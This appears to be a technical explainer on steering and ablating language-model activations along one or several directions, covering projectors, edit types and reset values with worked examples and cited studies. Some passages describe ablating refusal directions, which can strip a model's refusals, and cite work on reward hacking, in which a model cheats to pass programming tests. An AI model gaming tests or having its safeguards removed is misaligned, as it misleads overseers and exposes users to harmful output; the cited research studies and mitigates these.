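# Steering and ablating language models along several directions at once, compared with a single steering vector

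## What are steering, ablation and a rank-k subspace?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing its weights. The most common edit moves those numbers along one direction, called a steering vector. Edits that act on several directions at once can capture more of a behaviour, but they can also disturb behaviours they weren't meant to change. The balance between these effects depends on the concept, the model and the kind of edit.

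### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of d numbers called its activation, h. In the smallest version of GPT-2, d is 768, and it is several thousand in larger models. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back, so h is a running sum, known as the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Each activation belongs to one layer and one token position, so steering a model requires choosing both.

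A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Steering rests on the idea that a concept, such as positive sentiment or refusal, may correspond to a direction in this space, so that the more strongly the concept is present, the farther the activation lies along that direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, split this idea into two tests. If adding the direction to activations brings about the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction is sufficient for it, and if removing the direction suppresses the behaviour, that is evidence that it is necessary.

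### The difference of means

The usual way to find such a direction starts from pairs of contrasting prompts, one that goes with the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at a chosen layer and token, and averages the differences over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

To study refusal of dangerous requests, Wang and colleagues used 200 contrasting examples of harmful and harmless requests and read the activation at the last token. Other experiments use multiple-choice questions that end in one of two answer letters. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) took the activation at that letter and randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, because otherwise the vector might have encoded little more than "A rather than B".

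Adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. To see this, let δᵢ be the difference for pair i and μ the mean of the δᵢ. The average squared distance between the δᵢ and a vector v equals their average squared distance from μ plus ‖μ − v‖², which is smallest when v = μ. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) states this result as a theorem. A smaller distance between activations need not mean a larger change in what the model writes, but the paper also reports behavioural evidence. On multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours in Llama-7B-Chat, the difference of means gave the desired answer a higher average probability than any other method tested.

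A difference of means also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* with two datasets of equal size, a balanced one that kept the natural mix of topics and a skewed one that drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. From each dataset, they built steering vectors by subtracting the average of all concepts from the average of the target concept. The vectors from the skewed set were close to the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and the steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the balanced set. So when a single vector fails, the concept may need more directions, or the one direction may have been a poor estimate.

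### Shifting along a direction

To steer with v, one scales it to length 1, which gives v̂, and adds a multiple of it to the activation:

h′ = h + αv̂

α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. This edit, called the shift, moves every activation by the same amount.

Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces steering to his own 2019 work, in which he and his colleagues added vectors to the hidden states of LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded today's models. They trained each vector until the frozen network reproduced one chosen sentence. In 2022 they did the same in GPT-2 and coined the term "steering vector", which then meant a vector that makes a model generate one exact sentence. In the same project, they subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones and used the difference to flip sentiment.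 *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) dropped the training and took the difference directly from the activations of two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Contrastive activation addition then averaged over many pairs, and by 2025 *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) described the difference of means as the most widely used method.

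Early GPT-2 experiments showed that the effect of steering depends heavily on where the vector is added. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) scored how closely the steered model reproduced a target sentence, with 100 for a perfect match. Adding a vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12 gave a score of 99 or more, compared with 34 at the input embedding and 7 just before the output. The effect also depended on the vector's strength, but did not change smoothly with it. Steering the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment changed nothing at multipliers of 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.5 the model produced repetitive text about bitterness, and at 2.0 it produced a clean "the taste is unpleasant."

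### Ablating a direction

Ablation removes what the activation already has along v̂:

h′ = h − v̂(v̂ᵀh)

The number v̂ᵀh is the coordinate of h along v̂. Subtracting v̂ times this number from h makes the coordinate zero. Unlike a shift, ablation moves each activation by an amount that depends on its coordinate, has no strength to tune, and has no further effect when applied again.

Zero is a convenient value for an ablated coordinate, but not necessarily the right one. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that an ablated activation may not be meaningful, and reports a model that produced nonsense after ablation. A clamp instead sets the coordinate to a chosen value, and an affine reset sets it to its value at a reference point, such as a class mean.

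### Subspaces and the projector

A rank-k subspace is the set of all combinations of k independent directions. For k = 1 it is a line through the origin, for k = 2 a plane. To compute with it, one chooses k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, an orthonormal basis, and writes them as the columns of a matrix V with d rows. The projector is then

P = VVᵀ

Multiplying h by Vᵀ gives its k coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by V turns them back into a vector of d numbers. The result, Ph, is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace; the rest, h − Ph, is at right angles to it. Ablating the subspace keeps only the rest:

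h′ = (I − P)h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. With k = 1 this is the one-direction formula again.

As a three-dimensional example, let the origin be a corner of a room and the subspace be the floor. A lamp hangs at (3, 4, 2), which is three metres along one wall, four along the other and two above the floor. Its projection onto the floor is the point directly beneath it, (3, 4, 0). Ablating the floor subspace removes this projection and leaves (0, 0, 2), the lamp's height. If we rotate the floor's axes to point along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), the lamp's floor coordinates change from 3 and 4 to 5 and 0, but its projection is still the same point. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *HeadEdit* that the projector depends only on the subspace, not on which orthonormal basis is used. A successful ablation therefore doesn't show whether the individual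 columns of V stand for separate concepts.

Subtracting components separately works only if the directions are perpendicular. Suppose we try to remove the lamp's floor coordinates by subtracting its components along (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which are not perpendicular. The components are 3 and 5, and subtracting both leaves (−3, 0, 2) instead of (0, 0, 2), because the directions overlap and the overlap is subtracted twice. To avoid this, one can make the directions orthonormal first or, as Wang and colleagues do, use a longer formula for P that corrects for the overlap.

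### Where the k directions come from

Most methods start with the same paired differences as the difference of means, stacked as the rows of an n × d matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean row and returns the directions along which the rows vary most. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can extract the leading directions without subtracting the mean. K-means clustering sorts the rows into k groups and uses the centre of each, so k = 1 gives the difference of means. Wang and colleagues compare all three and point out that adding a direction to PCA or SVD leaves the earlier ones unchanged, whereas k-means may return a different set of centres for each k. One can instead train the directions by gradient descent so that the steered model produces the desired output. Subramani and colleagues did this for one vector at a time, and the same optimisation can train the k columns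 of V.

Subtracting the mean in PCA can remove the direction that all the paired differences share. Consider four paired differences in two dimensions: (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 2) and (4, −2). Their mean is (4, 0), so the difference of means points along the first axis. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2), which vary only along the second axis, so the first principal component lies along that axis. A rank-1 subspace from this recipe is at right angles to the steering vector, and ablating it would leave untouched the component that every pair shares. Im and Li describe the limiting case in which every pair differs by an identical vector. The difference of means then recovers that vector exactly, while the first principal component does not exist because there is no variation.

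Leaving the mean in helps SVD find the mean's direction but doesn't guarantee it. SVD then works from the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, and *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (2026), a statistics paper, explains that the first direction therefore tends to align with the mean. It does in the example, but if the second coordinates were all 5 or −5, the variation would outweigh the mean and the first direction would miss it again.

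The names of the recipes are a poor guide to whether they keep the mean difference. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions of PCA. "Diff PCA" works on the paired differences, so a standard PCA routine will subtract their mean. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair, which turns every pair into two opposite vectors, δᵢ/2 and −δᵢ/2. These already average zero, so the routine subtracts nothing and keeps the mean difference.

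He et al. measured how much of the mean difference lies inside a rank-8 subspace from centred PCA, on a task where a model must decide whether to call an external tool. The subspace contained 79.6% of the mean difference's squared length for Gemma-3-4B, 62.1% for Qwen3-4B and 43.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. To keep all of the mean difference, they make its direction one of the eight and choose the other seven from the variation at right angles to it. On Llama this raised the accuracy of the tool decision from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary tool calls that the model still made from 94.0% to 97.5%. These gains are small and come from one model on one task, and the method edits the last activation before the output instead of one in the middle of the network.

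A wider comparison suggests that the loss can be large when k = 1. In Im and Li's multiple-choice test of refusal, the difference of means gave the desired answer an average probability of 87.5%, against 64.5% for the first principal component of the differences. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) also centres the differences, so its rank-1 edit is not equivalent to an ordinary steering vector. An advantage of rank 2 over rank 1 in its data therefore does not show that a plane works better than the difference of means.

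### Measuring what an edit does

The target effect is the change that an edit makes in the behaviour it is meant to change. One way to measure it is to have a second language model, the judge, decide whether each of the edited model's responses shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues count a response as a success only if it is also coherent, so their score can drop as k grows, even while refusal keeps falling, because more responses are incoherent.

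The other common measure skips the writing. It compares the log-probabilities that the model gives to two fixed answers, for instance

m = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

and takes the change in m after the edit. A change of 2.1 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about eight. The margin registers small shifts that a yes-or-no verdict would miss, but it needs careful handling. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which measures sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user) in this way, shows each question in both answer orders because one of its models picked option A 93% of the time. Margins and written text can also disagree. He and colleagues added a steering vector at a single position in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, and the next-token scores moved for every prompt while not one response changed. The opposite happened in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026): on a third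 of the test items the sycophantic answer was to disagree, so a vector that made the model more agreeable lowered the measured log-odds there, although the model's free-form answers became strongly sycophantic.

The collateral effect is the change in any other behaviour, measured with the same tools. Sharma and colleagues ablate the subspace for one category of refusal, such as copyright, and record the margin on each of the others. Selectivity is the target effect divided by the collateral effect. For rank-1 subspaces in Gemma-2-9B, the target and collateral effects averaged 2.1 and 1.2, a selectivity of 1.75. All the behaviours in that experiment were kinds of refusal, so the figure describes spillover between closely related behaviours. Because selectivity is a ratio, it can be high even when an edit has little effect on the target.

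Such numbers mean little without a control, because any large enough change to a model's activations will disturb it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. Sharma and colleagues replaced their learned rank-2 subspaces with random ones and found that the learned subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times larger, depending on the model.

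Capability cost is the loss of general ability or of coherent text. To check it, He and colleagues use MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They don't use either benchmark to choose the rank or strength. Such benchmarks can miss stilted or repetitive text, so many experiments also have the judge rate fluency. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest steering at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. They also asked 23 people to rate 296 responses, and the human ranking of the methods matched the judge's.

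## Which edits can be made to a subspace, and when does the number of directions matter?

An edit to a subspace replaces an activation's k coordinates there, z = Vᵀh, with new coordinates g(z), and keeps the part of the activation that is perpendicular to the subspace:

h′ = h + V(g(z) − z)

Each kind of edit is a different rule g. In the table, a, c and τ are lists of k numbers that the researcher fixes in advance, and λ is a strength between 0 and 1.

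| Edit | New activation h′ | New coordinates | What it keeps inside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + Va | z + a | The differences between activations |
| Ablation | h − VVᵀh | 0 | Nothing |
| Clamp | h − VVᵀh + Vc | c | Nothing |
| Partial removal | h − λVVᵀh | (1 − λ)z | The ratios between the coordinates |
| One-sided cap | h − V max(0, z − τ) | min(z, τ) | Every coordinate at or below its limit |

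### What the edits do to the coordinates

A shift adds the same amount to every activation's coordinate, so the differences between prompts remain. If one prompt's activation has a coordinate of 2 and another's has 7, a shift of 3 gives 5 and 10, which are still 5 apart. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* shows the effect in Llama 3 8B. The unshifted model answered a harmless question about changing careers and refused a harmful request, while the shifted model refused both, so its behaviour depended on the prompt as well as on the strength of the edit. A clamp gives both activations the same coordinate, and in the same model the clamped value nearly determined on its own whether the model refused.

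Ablation is the clamp with c = 0, and the affine reset is the clamp with c taken from a reference point. Any clamp is equivalent to ablating the subspace and then adding Vc.

Partial removal scales the coordinates down. At λ = 0.5, coordinates of 6 and 2 become 3 and 1, and applying it again halves them again. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by how much the edit depends on the current activation. It places ablation among the corrections of the form h + s(bᵀh)a, which measure the activation along b and change it along a. Setting a = b = v̂ gives ablation at s = −1 and partial removal at values of s between −1 and 0. In trained versions, the directions are learned by gradient descent.

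A one-sided cap changes a coordinate only when it passes a limit. Meek and colleagues used one in Qwen3.5-27B against reward hacking, in which the model cheats to pass a programming task's tests instead of solving the task. For a single direction, their cap replaces the coordinate p with min(p, τ), and their floor replaces it with max(p, τ). They cap a direction linked to cheating and put a floor under a direction linked to the model citing its written rules. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the name "activation capping" for what Meek and colleagues would call a floor. This edit keeps the coordinate from falling below a minimum along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters.

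With several directions, the effect of a cap depends on the choice of basis, while the effect of ablation does not. If a point has coordinates 3 and 4, a cap of 4.5 on each coordinate does nothing. If we rotate the axes so that the same point has coordinates 5 and 0, the cap cuts the first to 4.5. Partial removal with a different strength for each direction also depends on the basis. Such edits make sense only if the individual columns of V are meaningful, which PCA and SVD don't guarantee.

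All five edits keep the perpendicular part (I − P)h exactly, but the model rescales it before the next layer uses it, because each layer's input is normalised, or divided by a measure of its size. Suppose that measure is the length, and we ablate the first two coordinates of (2, 1, 3). The length drops from 3.74 to 3, so the third coordinate after normalisation rises from 0.80 to 1.00, although the edit didn't change it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this effect for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Setting a head's output to zero can change the activation's size a great deal, and the rescaling then makes up for part of what the head contributed.

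### Several fixed vectors add up to one

Suppose we add k steering vectors to the activation at one layer, each with a fixed coefficient:

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ = h + Va

The term Va doesn't depend on h, so it is a single vector, w, that is the same for every prompt and token. If ŵ is w divided by its length and α = ‖w‖, the edit becomes h′ = h + αŵ, an ordinary shift along one direction. This holds for any k, and the vectors don't need to be perpendicular. In the room from the earlier example, moving every object 3 metres along one wall and 4 along the other moves it 5 metres in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

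A fixed shift by several directions therefore has the same effect as a shift by some single vector. Extra directions can only help to find the right vector, by widening the search from a line to a k-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues describe their k-direction shift this way, and choose its coefficients and layer by trying many settings on a validation set.

With PCA or SVD, a thorough search over k + 1 coefficients includes every option available with k, because the last coefficient can be zero. The best validation score therefore can't fall as k grows, even if the new direction has nothing to do with the behaviour. A rise on fresh prompts is more informative, but it means only that the smaller search missed a better vector. A single vector, the weighted sum of the directions, would still be enough to control the behaviour. The number of trials also grows quickly with k. With five candidate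 values per coefficient, one direction takes 5 trials and five directions take 3,125.

Some subspace methods steer with a single vector. For each concept, Xenos and colleagues look for a k-dimensional subspace in which the target concept's activations are large and those of other concepts are close to zero. They then project the target's average displacement onto this subspace and add the resulting vector. The subspace determines which part of the displacement is kept, but the edit has one direction whatever k is.

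Meek and colleagues also reduced two vectors to one. They built the first from sentences in which the model decides to cheat and the second from sentences in which it decides against cheating. Adding the second unit vector and subtracting the first, in equal amounts, would push activations away from cheating and towards declining. This is the same as shifting them along the difference between the two unit vectors. The experiment used this single direction, which the paper calls u.

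The proof requires all the vectors to be added at the same layer. A vector added at layer 10 passes through ten more layers before a second vector is added at layer 20. Because those layers aren't linear, one fixed vector at either layer generally can't replace both.

### Edits that depend on the activation

Ablation moves an activation h by −VVᵀh, which depends on h. In the room example, ablating the floor moves an object at (3, 4, 2) by (−3, −4, 0) and one at (5, 0, 2) by (−5, 0, 0). No fixed vector can produce both displacements, and neither can ablating a single direction, because it leaves the other floor coordinate in place. Activations with different coordinates in the subspace need different displacements, and if the coordinates vary in all k directions, so do the displacements. Rank therefore matters for ablation. A clamp also adds Vc, but this is a fixed vector and so a shift along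 one direction, which means the clamp's rank comes from its ablation step.

The difference between ablating a subspace and adding a fixed vector depends on how widely the activations vary within the subspace. Let h̄ be the mean activation and P the orthogonal projection onto the k-dimensional subspace. The fixed shift closest to the ablation is −Ph̄, and the average squared distance between the results of the two edits is the sum of the variances of the k coordinates. If a coordinate averages 10 and rarely leaves the range from 9 to 11, ablating it is nearly the same as shifting it by −10. If it has the same average but ranges from −20 to 40, that shift can leave it as far as 30 from zero, whereas ablation always sets it to zero.

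A shift can also span more than one direction if its coefficients vary with the input, but only if they vary relative to one another. Xenos and colleagues scale the strength of their shift by the norm of each token's activation. Applying that rule to k vectors would scale all the coefficients together, which would change only the displacement's length. Conditional steering adds a fixed vector only when the prompt's activation is similar enough to a chosen condition, so it adds either that vector or nothing, which is again one direction. A separate switch for each of k directions would allow up to 2ᵏ displacements, which together span the subspace.

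*VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards particular human values, includes three kinds of coefficient in one formula. The first is constant, the second depends on the human value, and the third is a magnitude set for each input by a probe, a classifier trained on activations. The third varies with the prompt, but along one direction it changes only how far the activation moves. Rotating the coordinates within a plane, g(z) = Rz, needs at least two dimensions.

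The two vectors in Meek and colleagues' experiment had a cosine similarity of 0.35, so they share a component, which is perpendicular to u. Meek and colleagues suspect that this component mostly reflects the model being about to finish its reasoning and act, which is when both kinds of sentence tend to occur. Shifting or capping along u leaves the shared component unchanged, but ablating both original vectors would remove the whole plane they span, including that component. The rank-2 edit could therefore disturb how the model finishes its reasoning.

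### Ablating directions that overlap

In the lamp example, subtracting two overlapping components at once gave the wrong result. Ablating the directions one after the other also gives the wrong result, for example when v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3).

1. Ablating v₁ leaves (0, 1, 3).
2. The coordinate of this activation along v₂ is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8v₂ = (0.48, 0.64, 0) leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 3).

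The coordinate along v₁ is now −0.48. The second step brought part of v₁ back, with the opposite sign, because v₂ points partly along v₁. In the reverse order the result is (0, −0.6, 3), whose coordinate is 0 along v₁ and −0.48 along v₂. Repeating both steps shrinks the leftover component but never fully removes it. In the original order, the coordinate along v₁ is −0.17 after the second round and −0.06 after the third. Each round multiplies it by 0.36, the square of the cosine between the two directions.

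Together, v₁ and v₂ span the first two axes, so a joint ablation gives (0, 0, 3). If the columns of a matrix B span the subspace but aren't orthonormal, the projector is

P = B(BᵀB)⁺Bᵀ

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. This equals the ordinary inverse when one exists, and it still works when one column is a combination of the others. In the example, Bᵀh = (2, 2) holds the coordinates along the two directions. BᵀB holds their overlaps, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, and its inverse turns (2, 2) into (1.25, 1.25). The part to remove is then 1.25v₁ + 1.25v₂ = (2, 1, 0). The same formula covers k-means centres that aren't perpendicular.

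Another solution is to choose each new direction so that it doesn't overlap with the earlier ones. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a property such as gender from vectors that represent text. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. A product of projections isn't a projection in general, as the example shows, but in INLP it is, because each classifier learns from data that no longer contains the earlier directions, so its own direction is perpendicular to them. Since rounding errors build up when many projectors are multiplied, the code instead adds up the projectors of the removed directions and projects onto the set of vectors that this sum sends to zero.

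### How many directions an ablation needs

Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds on GloVe embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed vector. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% accuracy after it. They concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

That count depends partly on the procedure. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. For two classes, ablating the direction of the difference between their means makes the means equal, so one direction is enough. For K classes, K − 1 directions are enough. A classifier's direction usually differs from the difference of means, so ablating it leaves a difference that the next classifier can use. Suppose the class means differ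 by (2, 1, 0) and the classifier uses only the first coordinate. Ablating (1, 0, 0) leaves a difference of (0, 1, 0), whereas ablating the direction of (2, 1, 0) leaves none.

*LEACE* compared the two approaches on BERT, an earlier language model, with 18 part-of-speech tags as the concept. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one. The direct method erased all linear information about the tags by removing 17 dimensions.

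*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single projection along the difference of means with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender information. The two methods gave similar protection against linear classifiers. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations, but adding random projections after the single targeted one gave scores similar to INLP's, so the advantage probably came from removing more dimensions, regardless of which ones. A rank-5 ablation of a language model could outperform a rank-1 ablation for the same reason, which can be checked by ablating the rank-1 direction together with four random ones.

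Equalizing the means doesn't necessarily remove all information about a concept. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test, a small neural network still recovered gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so they may respond to information that a linear classifier can't use. If a second direction improves an ablation, the first may have missed part of the mean difference, or the model may rely on a pattern that the means don't capture. The improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

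### One layer or many

After an ablation, the next layer computes an output f(h′) from the edited activation and adds it to that activation, so the coordinates in the subspace change from zero to Vᵀf(h′). They stay at zero only if the layer writes nothing into the subspace. The layer can restore the removed component in two ways. It can compute the component from the perpendicular part of the activation, which may still carry information about the concept, or copy it from other tokens if the edit skipped them. Editing every token, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* does, prevents only the copying.

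For this reason, researchers usually ablate at many layers, although they shift at only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, follow this convention and ablate at every layer. Wang and colleagues ablate in the middle third of the network. The convention makes sense because the edits accumulate differently:

- A shift of 4 at each of eight layers adds up to 32, before counting how the layers respond, because the residual stream carries each addition forward.
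- Partial removal compounds. At λ = 0.5, eight layers reduce what was there at the start to 1/256, about 0.4%, while a component written just before the last edit still keeps half its size.
- An ablation or clamp only corrects what has changed since the previous one, so the coordinates return to the same values each time.

Caps, like clamps, can be repeated across layers, but the evidence on whether they need to be is mixed. *The Assistant Axis* got useful effects only by capping several neighbouring layers at once, and its best settings covered 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Meek and colleagues capped only layer 35, and one setting reduced cheating from 27% to 3% of 60 attempts. The two experiments used different models, behaviours and thresholds, so comparing them doesn't show which of these determines the number of layers needed.

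Later layers can also compensate for an ablation without restoring the removed direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated whole layers of a language model and found that later attention layers partly made up for the loss, while late feed-forward layers, which normally weaken the leading prediction, weakened it less. The ablations still changed the output, but much less than they would have without this compensation. The compensation peaked at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed their contributions.

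*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a similar case from earlier work, in which a group of attention heads completes a sentence with the right name. When the heads that normally supply the name are ablated, a backup head starts supplying it. Given these experiments, a weak effect from ablating a direction at one layer is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that direction. The experiments remove whole components, though, so they don't measure how strongly a model compensates for losing a small subspace.

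Perpendicular directions can affect each other across layers too. Ablating v₁ at one layer doesn't change the coordinate along a perpendicular v₂ at that layer, but the next layer computes its output from the whole activation, so the amount it writes along v₂ can change. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention, and they looked for refusal directions that stay unaffected when the others are ablated. An orthonormal basis therefore makes the algebra correct at one layer but doesn't guarantee that the k directions act separately on the model.

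Editing at many layers also raises the question of which activations to use for estimating the directions. An edit at layer 5 gives layer 6 activations that the unedited model never produces, so directions and means estimated from the unedited model may no longer fit. *LEACE* warns that edits fitted independently and then applied together may fail to erase the concept. It instead fits the layers in order, applying each edit before computing the activations used to fit the next. Storing these activations took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments, and recomputing them instead makes the compute grow with the square of the number of layers. *LocUS* (2026), which steers selected attention heads, uses less compute by estimating all its steering vectors in a single pass, and adds them only at the last token.

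*LEACE* used the sequential procedure to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several models. The paper measured the damage as prediction loss in bits per byte of text. LLaMA 7B's loss was 0.69 both without any edit and after a control that erased random subspaces of the same rank at every layer. Erasing the part-of-speech subspace with *LEACE* raised the loss to 1.73. An older method that projects out the same information without adjusting for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. The *LEACE* edit moves each activation less because it resets the coordinates to the values that a linear prediction from the rest of the activation would give. The older method destroyed other information at every layer, so its result alone would have greatly overstated how much the model depends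 on parts of speech.

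## To what value should the edited subspace be reset?

Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B did far more damage with an older method than with *LEACE*. The older method ignores correlations between coordinates, and it also resets the erased coordinates to zero instead of to their average. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed, but algebra shows how each can do harm.

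### Why zero is not neutral

The contributions that layers add to the residual stream need not average to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that a zero coordinate may not mean the behaviour is absent, because typical activations often lie far from the origin and most behaviours are typically present to some degree. If a coordinate averages 10 and rarely leaves the range from 6 to 14, ablating it to zero gives it a value that the model almost never produces.

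How far an edit moves an activation depends on the mean μ of the activations and on their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. Ablation moves h by −Ph. Splitting h into μ and the deviation h − μ gives the average squared displacement:

E‖Ph‖² = ‖Pμ‖² + 2(Pμ)ᵀE[P(h − μ)] + E‖P(h − μ)‖²

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The last term is the sum of the variances of the k coordinates in the subspace, tr(PΣ), where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An edit that resets the subspace to its mean, h′ = h − P(h − μ), moves h by the deviation alone. The two results are

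- ablation to zero: ‖Pμ‖² + tr(PΣ)
- reset to the mean: tr(PΣ)

Suppose activations along a single direction have mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Ablating the direction gives a mean squared displacement of 100 + 4 = 104, while resetting it to its mean gives 4. Adding a second, perpendicular direction with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 raises the totals to 109 + 5 = 114 and 5. In both cases, about 96% of the mean squared displacement from ablation comes from the mean activation, which is the same for every prompt.

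Ablation is equivalent to resetting the subspace to its mean and then adding a fixed shift of −Pμ. The reset removes the differences between prompts within the subspace, while the shift acts as an unintended steering vector. If a model behaves differently after an ablation, either part may be responsible. Running the reset on its own separates their effects.

### Coordinates with very large means

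Some coordinates have means so large that the choice between resetting them to zero and to the mean decides whether the model still works. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied single entries of the activation that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence has at most four of these among about 40,000 entries, located at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 (standard deviation 141.0) and the next −1,507.0 (standard deviation 83.0). By the formula above, the average squared displacement is about 8.8 million if both are set to zero and about 27,000 if they are reset to their means.

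Sun and colleagues tried both edits at the layer where these entries first appear. When they zeroed the entries, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became infinite, and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they reset the entries to their means, perplexity on encyclopedia text was 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm, as expected, since their values were already close to zero.

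Zeroing does not break every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on more models. Zeroing raised perplexity on encyclopedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Resetting to the mean left perplexity unchanged in all three. A massive activation is defined as one that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median, so the displacement was large in every model. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly distinguished the models that broke from those that didn't. The displacement formula can therefore help identify risky edits, but not how much damage they will do.

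These entries can also affect edits along directions that mostly point elsewhere. If a steering direction has a component of only 0.01 along the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B, that entry alone contributes about 26 to the first token's coordinate along the direction. Ablating the direction at every token would then move the first token's activation by about 26, almost entirely along other axes. Resetting the coordinate to a single mean for all tokens wouldn't fix this, because the first token's mean is so different from the others. Owen and colleagues handled this by computing one set of means for the starting token and another for later tokens.

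### Affine concept editing

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes affine concept editing (ACE), which replaces zero with the average activation of prompts that don't show the behaviour. The edit has four steps:

1. Take the difference of means, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, at its full length, where μ⁺ is the mean with the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean without it.
2. Subtract the part of h that lies along v.
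3. Add the part of μ⁻ that lies along v.
4. Add αv, where α sets how much of the behaviour the edited activation should have.

In one formula, with v̂ as v scaled to length 1, this is

h′ = h − v̂v̂ᵀh + v̂v̂ᵀμ⁻ + αv

The constants follow from requiring the edited activations to have mean μ⁻ at α = 0 and mean μ⁺ at α = 1. The requirement at α = 0 fixes the reference value in step 3. Subtracting this requirement from the one at α = 1 shows that the added vector must be μ⁺ − μ⁻. The class means differ only along v, so they have the same component perpendicular to v, and the edited means match them in every dimension.

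Suppose the average coordinate along v̂ is 10 for prompts with the behaviour and 6 for prompts without it, so v has length 4. ACE sets every coordinate to 6 at α = 0, 8 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 1. Plain ablation sets it to 0, which is 6 below the "no behaviour" average, although the two averages are only 4 apart. An earlier recipe ablates the direction and then adds v to restore the behaviour, but this gives 4, which is still below the average for prompts without the behaviour.

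The paper tested ACE on refusal in ten open-weight models. It edited every token at one layer near the middle of the network, and Llama 3 70B judged whether each response was a refusal. ACE controlled refusal more uniformly across prompts than a shift did, but not perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts gave nearly the same refusal rates at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, which both lie outside the range between the two class means. The paper suggests that the steering vector may be flawed or the edit may leave some information about the concept in the activation.

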